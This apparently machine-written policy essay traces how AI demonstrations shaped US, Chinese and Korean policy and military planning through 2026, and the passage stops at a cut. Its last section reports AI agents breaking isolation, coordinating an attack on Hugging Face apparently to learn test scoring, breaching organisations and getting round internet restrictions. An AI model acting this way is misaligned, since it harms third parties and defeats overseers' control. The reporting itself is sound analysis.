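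South Korea also responded to DeepSeek, this time with much more money. ZDNet Korea's *[알파고 10년 ②] 챗GPT 충격에 깨어난 한국…AI 경쟁 속 질주* (2026) presents ChatGPT and R1 as the shocks that renewed the race, and reports an AI budget of 9.9 trillion won for 2026. That is about fifty times the yearly average of the AlphaGo plan. The government is also supporting Korean teams that are building models that do not depend on foreign companies. But the president elected in June 2025 had promised to make the country one of the top three in AI, so it is hard to say how much of this budget is due to DeepSeek.

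### Who gains from a Sputnik moment?

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in many AI companies and campaigned against rules that might slow them down. Such rules would be harder to defend if Americans believed they were in a race with China.

OpenAI openly used DeepSeek to support an existing request, much as supporters of federal education spending used Sputnik in 1957. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals in which it described DeepSeek as state-controlled and warned that America's lead was narrow. One proposal was that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted material, because Chinese companies would do so anyway. OpenAI had been defending that practice in court since 2023.

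Those who spread the phrase in China also had something to gain. Kai-Fu Lee's fund invests in the companies that a national AI effort would help. The professors quoted in The New York Times had advised on the 2017 plan, which looked more urgent if it was a response to a historic shock. They may well have been right about the officials they met, but their account would be stronger if other records from 2016 supported it.

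The developer of a demonstration can benefit as well. AlphaGo's victory embarrassed South Korea, but ten years later it was helping Google do business there. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a partnership with the South Korean government, it presented the work as "building on the AlphaGo legacy".

Politicians also use the phrase "Sputnik moment" about subjects other than AI, often to ask for funding. In January 2011 Barack Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more spending on biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. No rival had launched anything comparable to Sputnik. Republicans had just won control of the House, and Congress was more interested in cutting the budget.

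## How do armed forces respond to demonstrations of AI?

Military leaders, too, ask for money when a rival succeeds, but to adopt a new weapon they must also train people, write rules for using it, and often take work away from units that have done it for decades. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires.

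### The demonstration point

In Horowitz's account, a new way of fighting first goes through a long period of experimentation, when nobody knows how well it will work. The demonstration point comes when its full strength becomes clear to other countries, usually in war. Britain completed an aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but admirals disagreed about whether carriers could replace battleships until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 and carriers decided the battles of the following year. A demonstration point can also come in peacetime, as it did with HMS Dreadnought.

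After a military innovation has been demonstrated, most countries know that it works, so adoption depends on what they can afford and how much they can change. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but an air force can carry them on bombers it already has. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to recruit and fight differently. After Hezbollah's attacks in Beirut in 1983, many younger groups adopted it, while older ones such as the Irish Republican Army did not. Carrier fleets require both money and reorganisation, and very few navies have them.

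The evidence for the organisational half of the theory is disputed. Horowitz tested it on 233 terrorist groups, but in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that the statistics no longer support the theory once they correct problems in his research design. They still think organisation matters, and have found that it limits the spread of drone warfare.

Much military AI is software that companies develop for civilian customers, so an armed force can buy it for far less than an aircraft carrier. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that organisation should matter more than money. The theory also gives a reason to be cautious about the AI events that made headlines. A victory at Go or a fluent chatbot shows that a technique works for some task, but officers still have to guess whether it would work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

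### Reveal or conceal

A country can impress a rival with a new weapon only by revealing it, but the rival may then find a way to defeat it. Green and Long describe this dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* and argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 100 to its owner in a war, and the chance of war is one in ten, so its expected value is 10. Revealing it would bring political influence worth 5. If the rival would then have an 80 per cent chance of defeating the weapon, the owner would lose 8 by revealing it and should keep it secret. If that chance is only 30 per cent, the owner would lose 3 and should reveal it. Even if that chance is 80 per cent, the owner should reveal the weapon if the rival has an even chance of discovering it anyway, because secrecy then protects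 an expected value of only 4.

States can also reveal just part of a capability. In August 1980 the American defence secretary announced that the United States could make aircraft very hard to see on radar, but the government did not acknowledge its first stealth attack aircraft until 1988. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they only half understand. It can also help them copy the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues discuss in *Correspondence* (2020).

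Companies have taken much of the choice about whether to reveal what AI can do away from armed forces. DeepMind and OpenAI demonstrated AlphaGo and ChatGPT publicly, so armed forces everywhere could learn of them at the same time. Governments have more control over what they reveal about military uses. They have a stronger reason to hide AI that is good at hacking than AI that is good at flying aircraft, because a method of breaking into a computer network loses most of its value once the network's owner learns of it and fixes the flaw.

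### What the Chinese military saw in AlphaGo

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reported that Chinese military writers took AlphaGo very seriously, and that the military held seminars on its match against Lee Sedol. The writers saw Go as a game of strategy, and concluded from Lee's defeat that machines might soon help commanders make decisions, or make some decisions faster than people could follow. In September 2017 a Chinese AI program beat human teams 7 to 1 in a computerised war game at the country's National Defence University.

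These writers were also studying American plans. One of the most prominent, Major General Hu Xiaofeng, had worked on computerised war games for years before AlphaGo. He compared AlphaGo with Deep Green, a DARPA project of the late 2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop. AlphaGo was a striking example of what such officers already wanted to build, so it is hard to say how much it influenced their plans.

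The Chinese military's later purchases are a better guide to its response than its officers' writings. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined about 66,000 public contracts that the military awarded between April and November 2020. They found 343 for AI equipment, or about 0.5 per cent, and estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. About a third of the AI contracts were for autonomous vehicles, and many others were for analysing intelligence or predicting when equipment would need repair. Few were for command decisions, the use that AlphaGo had made famous.

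Public contracts leave out the most secret work, so the military may have been secretly developing AI for commanders. But four years after the match, the spending in these contracts was mainly on practical uses of image recognition and robotics, which would have been attractive even without AlphaGo.

Chinese companies responded faster to DeepSeek R1. In February 2025, within weeks of its release, the state arms manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's model. By October, Reuters had seen a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders invite companies to bid for contracts, so they show demand but not whether soldiers use the model.

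### Plans that came before the famous events

The United States announced its own military AI plans before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched an initiative that became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" uses better technology to make up for an opponent's advantages, such as larger numbers. The first two offsets relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of the third. In February 2016, a month before the match, the Pentagon requested about $18 billion for it over five years.

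The name fell out of use after the change of administration in 2017, but some of the effort continued. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, because analysts could not watch all of it. He wanted working software by the end of the year, and the first programs were in use in the Middle East that December.

The Pentagon started Maven, which used deep neural networks, four and a half years after AlexNet, when companies had been using the method for some time. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested, and other companies took over. The department slowly built Maven up from a video tool into a system for combining intelligence and choosing targets, and by September 2026 the trade publication Defense One was calling it the Pentagon's "everything app".

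### AlphaDogfight

DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials come closest to an AI contest staged by an armed force for its own purposes. They were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme to make pilots more willing to trust AI, which DARPA had announced in May 2019. DARPA planned to start with simulations, then move to small aircraft and finally to full-sized ones.

Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. In August 2020 the programs fought ones written by the organisers at Johns Hopkins University, then each other. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Heron's program had trained by reinforcement learning in some four billion simulations. On the last day it won all five dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who used a virtual-reality headset.

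The simulation gave the program several advantages. The program always received the exact position of the other aircraft, whereas the pilot had to look for his opponent. Both sides could use only guns at close range, although modern fighters usually try to use missiles from much further away. The program was also very good at firing while flying straight at its opponent, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. The pilot changed his tactics and lasted longer in the fifth fight, but five fights gave him little time to learn.

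Twenty days after the match, Defense Secretary Mark Esper praised the result in a speech and said that full-sized aircraft would compete in 2024. The programme had included flights from the start, so his announcement doesn't show that the match changed the plan. AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft took part in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots, who did not have to take over.

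DARPA announced the flight seven months later without saying which side had won. Given Green and Long's argument, we would expect this kind of partial disclosure. Rivals learned that AI could fly a real fighter in close combat, but not how well.

By the prior-plans test, AlphaDogfight did not cause the later tests, but it may have made them easier to defend, since few outsiders had heard of the programme before. China was also working on the problem by then. In June 2021 Chinese state media reported that an AI program had beaten a leading Chinese pilot in simulated combat, but they gave too little detail to compare the two programs.

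### A task force after ChatGPT

The Pentagon took longer to respond to ChatGPT. On 10 August 2023, a little over eight months after ChatGPT's release, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. By that autumn, the task force had collected more than 180 proposed uses from across the department. It examined which would work and what could go wrong. Meanwhile, the Space Force told its staff to stop using such tools on government computers because of the risk to data.

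The task force finished in December 2024. A new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, replaced it, with about $100 million for trials in fields such as planning, logistics and intelligence. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, it offered a chatbot to most of its staff.

The public release of ChatGPT fairly clearly prompted the Pentagon to consider giving chatbots to its whole workforce. The Pentagon had funded language research for decades, but it had no such plan in late 2022. Officials still studied the subject for sixteen months before they paid for trials on any scale.

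The Pentagon announced well before ChatGPT existed that it would revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported the planned revision in 2022. The department issued the new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023, replacing one from November 2012. This was eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT did not prompt the decision to revise the policy.

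### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the four companies with Pentagon contracts from July 2025. It had put its models on classified networks in 2024, and says it was the first frontier laboratory to do so. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and to require contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

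On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The dispute then went through two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that a judge in California suspended one designation and Trump's order on 26 March, and struck down that designation in August for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. It also reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under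 FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not require proof that Anthropic meant any harm, and thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the exclusion was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

#### Mythos despite the ban

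In April, with the dispute unresolved, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Parts of the government wanted it immediately. Axios reported that month that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using the model, and Bloomberg reported that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it too.

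The Pentagon dealt with the contradiction by treating Mythos as a separate matter. In May, its technology chief, Emil Michael, called the model a "separate national security moment" for the whole government, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. He was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November.

An impressive demonstration therefore led officials to make exceptions but did not settle who sets the terms of use. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers for most purposes, and by 1 May it had agreements with eight companies, including Google and xAI, to use their products on classified systems. Few of them had a substitute for Mythos that spring, so officials had the most reason to make an exception for that model.

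### Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, about two months after Mythos Preview appeared and three months after the break with Anthropic. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains these main orders:

- Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
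- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.
- Within 90 days, the Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09, and then review it every year.
- Within 120 days, agencies must revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect the contract rules to the dispute with Anthropic. But Horowitz, who helped run the Pentagon's policy on new technologies, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. He says officials already expected an update to the weapons directive, and that the Biden memorandum also made commanders responsible for their use of AI. The privacy group EPIC disagrees, and in *White House Publishes National Security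 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it dismisses the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as lip service.

The prior-plans test supports Horowitz on most of the memorandum's contents. The Pentagon had been demanding since January that it be free to use AI for any lawful purpose, and it had several suppliers by May. The memorandum mainly extended the Pentagon's position on contracts to the intelligence agencies and gave that position the president's authority. It did not cause Anthropic's exclusion, which rests on an older procurement law.

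Officials have been slower to carry out the orders. The deadline for the weapons directive was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. The revision is difficult partly because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wanted the revision to resolve this problem. The 120-day orders were due on 3 October, but much of that work is internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has progressed.

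Staffing is another obstacle. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects, but in February only three of ten approved posts were filled in the office that teaches staff the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI. In a survey of ten projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. We would expect this kind of delay under Horowitz's theory, since buying a model is much easier than changing the organisation that uses it.

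### Weeks for an announcement, years for a budget

The war in Ukraine may be a truer demonstration than any of these contests and releases, at least of cheap drones. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) repeats an estimate that such drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Many of those drones had human operators, so the war has shown the value of cheap aircraft more clearly than the value of AI.

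The Pentagon responded in August 2023 with Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The army issued its own orders the next day, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will not begin operating until October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command's leader will need Senate confirmation and that its planned budget powers may require a new law. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in its own defence bill.

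| Event | Early official response | Later, costlier step |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Defence secretary's speech, 20 days | Dogfight with real aircraft, 37 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Task force, 8 months | About $100 million for trials, 24 months |
| Drone war in Ukraine, from February 2022 | Replicator, 18 months | New command due to operate, 67 months |

A defence secretary can give a speech or set up a committee with money the department already has. New spending has to wait for the budget, which the Pentagon starts to plan about two years ahead. When ChatGPT appeared, officials had almost finished the request for fiscal 2024. The first budget they could draft from the start with ChatGPT in mind was for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, 22 months after the release. Doctrine can take longer, and the Pentagon went ten years without updating its weapons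 directive.

These delays make it easy to credit the wrong event. By the time a new budget arrives, several other demonstrations have usually taken place, and officials can cite whichever one Congress remembers best.

The leaders setting up the new command want to shorten the wait. In a letter of 19 October 2026, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops. A company that won such a contest could expect an order instead of a study. The letter gave no start date for the tests.

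## Did Claude Mythos Preview reverse United States policy on frontier AI?

Claude Mythos Preview led the Pentagon to make an exception to its ban on Anthropic and also affected civilian policy. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, the Trump administration had spent almost fifteen months removing federal rules on AI. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days after that, his Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two newer models offline.

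Several lawyers and policy analysts credit Mythos Preview with this change. The timing partly supports their view, but officials had worked on similar reviews before the model appeared, and the review they adopted is voluntary.

### A model that few people could try

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could often work out how to exploit the flaws too, mostly without human help. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning.

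Anthropic withheld the model from the public because attackers could have used the same skill. It wanted defenders to repair important software first, and it still needed better safeguards to block dangerous requests. It gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

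Anyone could try ChatGPT, but most people had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) says this was the first time a company had declared its own model too powerful for the public, though OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for several months for fear of misuse. Many researchers thought that fear was exaggerated. There was stronger evidence for concern about Mythos Preview, partly because a government body had tested it.

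### What British testers measured

The testers worked for the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

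The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network at the start. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly protected networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

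### GPT-5.5, three weeks later

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) says that Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model.

The AI Security Institute's May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6, and also finished a second simulation that the first version had failed to finish. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, because a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the long run would have two or fewer successes in about 38 per cent of sets of ten.

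Anthropic was therefore only a few weeks ahead by the runner-up test. The institute attributed such advances largely to general improvements in programming and independent work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, any laboratory with a good enough general model would have reached this point without a special hacking project.

GPT-5.5 would probably have alarmed officials less if it had come first. OpenAI released it to the public with guardrails and offered less restricted versions to vetted defenders, so the launch looked fairly ordinary. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available and cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos openly made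 the danger much easier for officials to grasp than a test score would have.

### American policy before April

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, among many other things required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect AI companies from differing state laws, and in March 2026 his administration proposed a national law that would override some of them.

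The government still tested some models under the Trump administration. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the center kept testing models from both companies.

### A ceremony cancelled at three hours' notice

In late April 2026, the White House cyber director's office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about Mythos Preview and other advanced models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes the White House as "scrambling" to understand what Mythos Preview could do. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 30 April officials blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access to the model.

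In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government assess their models before release, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that cites CNBC. Meanwhile, officials drafted an order to set up a wider voluntary review. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon.

Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due to begin, when some of the executives were already on their way, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not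 want to endanger America's lead.

Sacks's concern about delay was reasonable, because the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, and one critic noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Companies that took part might have launched later than those that did not, and the government's testers might have struggled to keep up. But no company had to take part, and the draft ruled out using the review to create a licensing system. Rivalry with China was also a reason to have a review, because Chinese hackers could exploit flaws in American software that nobody had fixed in time.

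Trump's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the American right had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the White House had no reliable way to settle such disagreements, so the outcome depended on who had spoken to the president last.

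Mythos Preview had created an opportunity to change policy, and officials had a proposal ready, but that was not enough to get the proposal signed. Without an established process, a single private call could override weeks of work by several agencies. Such a process would have let Sacks object earlier and given his opponents a chance to reply.

On 29 May, Lee wrote that federal regulation of AI safety was on indefinite hold. Trump signed a revised order four days later. Anyone who applied the persistence test that week would have concluded too early that the announcement had failed to change policy.

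### The order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to the cancelled draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) identifies two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

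The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.
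4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This review takes place in the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, who would normally receive it before the public. Many accounts mistakenly describe it as taking place in the 30 days before public release. The order also directed agencies to protect their own computers and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

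The review was voluntary, but developers had reasons to take part. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, expected the leading laboratories to join partly to avoid stricter rules later. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

### Was the review already planned?

Most of the ideas in the order predated Mythos Preview. One of Axios' sources said a testing framework had been in the works before the model's release. That framework put the Pentagon in charge of testing models for use by federal, state and local governments, so it was narrower than a plan to review models before other customers could use them.

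Other parts came from the Biden years. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of how well AI models could support cyberattacks. Under his 2023 order, the government received information about new models, though on very different terms from those in Trump's order.

| Policy | Which models | What the government receives | Duty | Longest review |
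|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order, 2023 | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Results of the developer's own tests | Mandatory | None set |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Access to the model | Voluntary | 90 days |
| Trump order, June 2026 | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Access to the model | Voluntary | 30 days |

PPC Land overstates Trump's change of policy by calling it a "full circle". His government regained an early look at new models, but only if their developers agreed. In one respect it asked for more than Biden had, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests.

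The argument that Mythos Preview was a cause of the order rests mainly on timing and on the judgement of people who follow the policy closely. Forrest traces the order to Anthropic's announcement. PPC Land reports that experts at the Council on Foreign Relations listed the model among the factors that directly accelerated the order. "Accelerated" is easier to defend than "caused" because it allows for the earlier work.

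The prior-plans test needs care here because Trump had rejected Biden's version of early review outright, whereas the oil-spill bills that stalled before the Exxon Valdez wreck already had many supporters in Congress. Early review was in Biden's order, but that doesn't show that Trump would have adopted it anyway. His rejection suggests that something had to change his officials' minds, and Mythos Preview is the most likely cause.

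Without Mythos Preview, another event would probably have changed officials' minds later. GPT-5.5's test results came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and in July AI agents broke into the systems of real companies. Mythos Preview probably brought some form of federal review forward by a few weeks to a few months.

The announcement may have had more influence on what the government reviews. Anthropic had warned about hacking, so the order covers hacking and lets the NSA decide which models count. The review does not cover help with biological weapons, which laboratories had also been testing for. If the first alarming model had been unusually good at biology, officials might have set up a different review under a different agency.

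### An export licence for a model

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some risky requests to an older model. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

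The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The June order did not prevent any of this. Its section on the review created no power to require licences, but it left agencies' existing powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them. Biden's officials had also planned to control exports of AI models. Their worldwide chip-licensing system, which Trump dropped in 2025, would have covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models too.

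Sacks had feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Within ten days of the order, one company did need a licence, but under export law and without a review. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, had called the alternative to a formal process "opaque and essentially lawless". The directive supports Ball's criticism more than Sacks's fear. If the review had been running in early June, testers might have found the weakness before Fable 5 reached the public.

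On 26 June the government let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

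The April announcement was at most an indirect cause of the directive, which responded to a specific weakness in a later product. But officials had been watching Anthropic's models closely since April and had already shown that they were willing to decide who could use them. They blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, and Anthropic added the roughly 150 organisations about a month later, on 2 June, after weeks of work with the government.

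### Europe and China

The American government's control over access also affected the European Commission. On 1 June the commission confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to let it use Mythos Preview. People interviewed by CNBC said that Anthropic had told the commission it needed American permission first, and that the American government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The commission already had access to a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, expected more models like Mythos and said that Europe was discussing them with the United States.

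The American review has much less effect on China. According to PPC Land, governance consultant Craig McDonogh believes Chinese laboratories will never submit their models to the American government. Ferren adds that researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos Preview's methods with open-weight models. The review can therefore give American defenders some extra time, but it cannot stop others from developing such capabilities.

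### Federal review by December 2026

In late July it was still unclear which models the review would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). A White House official said soon afterwards the agencies had met their August deadline, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. But the administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore had little way to judge how strict the review was.

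The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, members of the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. They agreed on dates for internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but announced no compulsory government review. By then the July break-ins had given officials a new reason to keep testing models, so the continued testing is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview had a lasting effect of its own.

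Some members of Congress want to make review compulsory. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations first, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The review would also cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the June order left out.

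The bill went to two House committees. In late November, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that no proposal in Congress for mandatory federal safety rules had become law. Until one does, Trump or a later president can revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

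## Did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 slow the laboratories down?

Laboratories can slow down without a law requiring it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the second half of 2026, when both held back training runs and models. By then their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The break-ins showed outsiders what the agents could do, and that some of them would do it without being asked, although nobody had planned them as demonstrations.

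### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked the model library Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

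In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged that the break-ins hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He was more worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that developers would not have corrected the behaviour by then.

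Other cases soon became public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

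By the runner-up test, OpenAI was not far ahead, because the earliest of Anthropic's cases happened before the attack on Hugging Face. But Anthropic announced its cases ten days after OpenAI traced that attack, and may have searched its own records more closely because of it. Anthropic's three separate breaches would probably also have caused less alarm on their own than 700 agents working together.

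### What the laboratories had promised before

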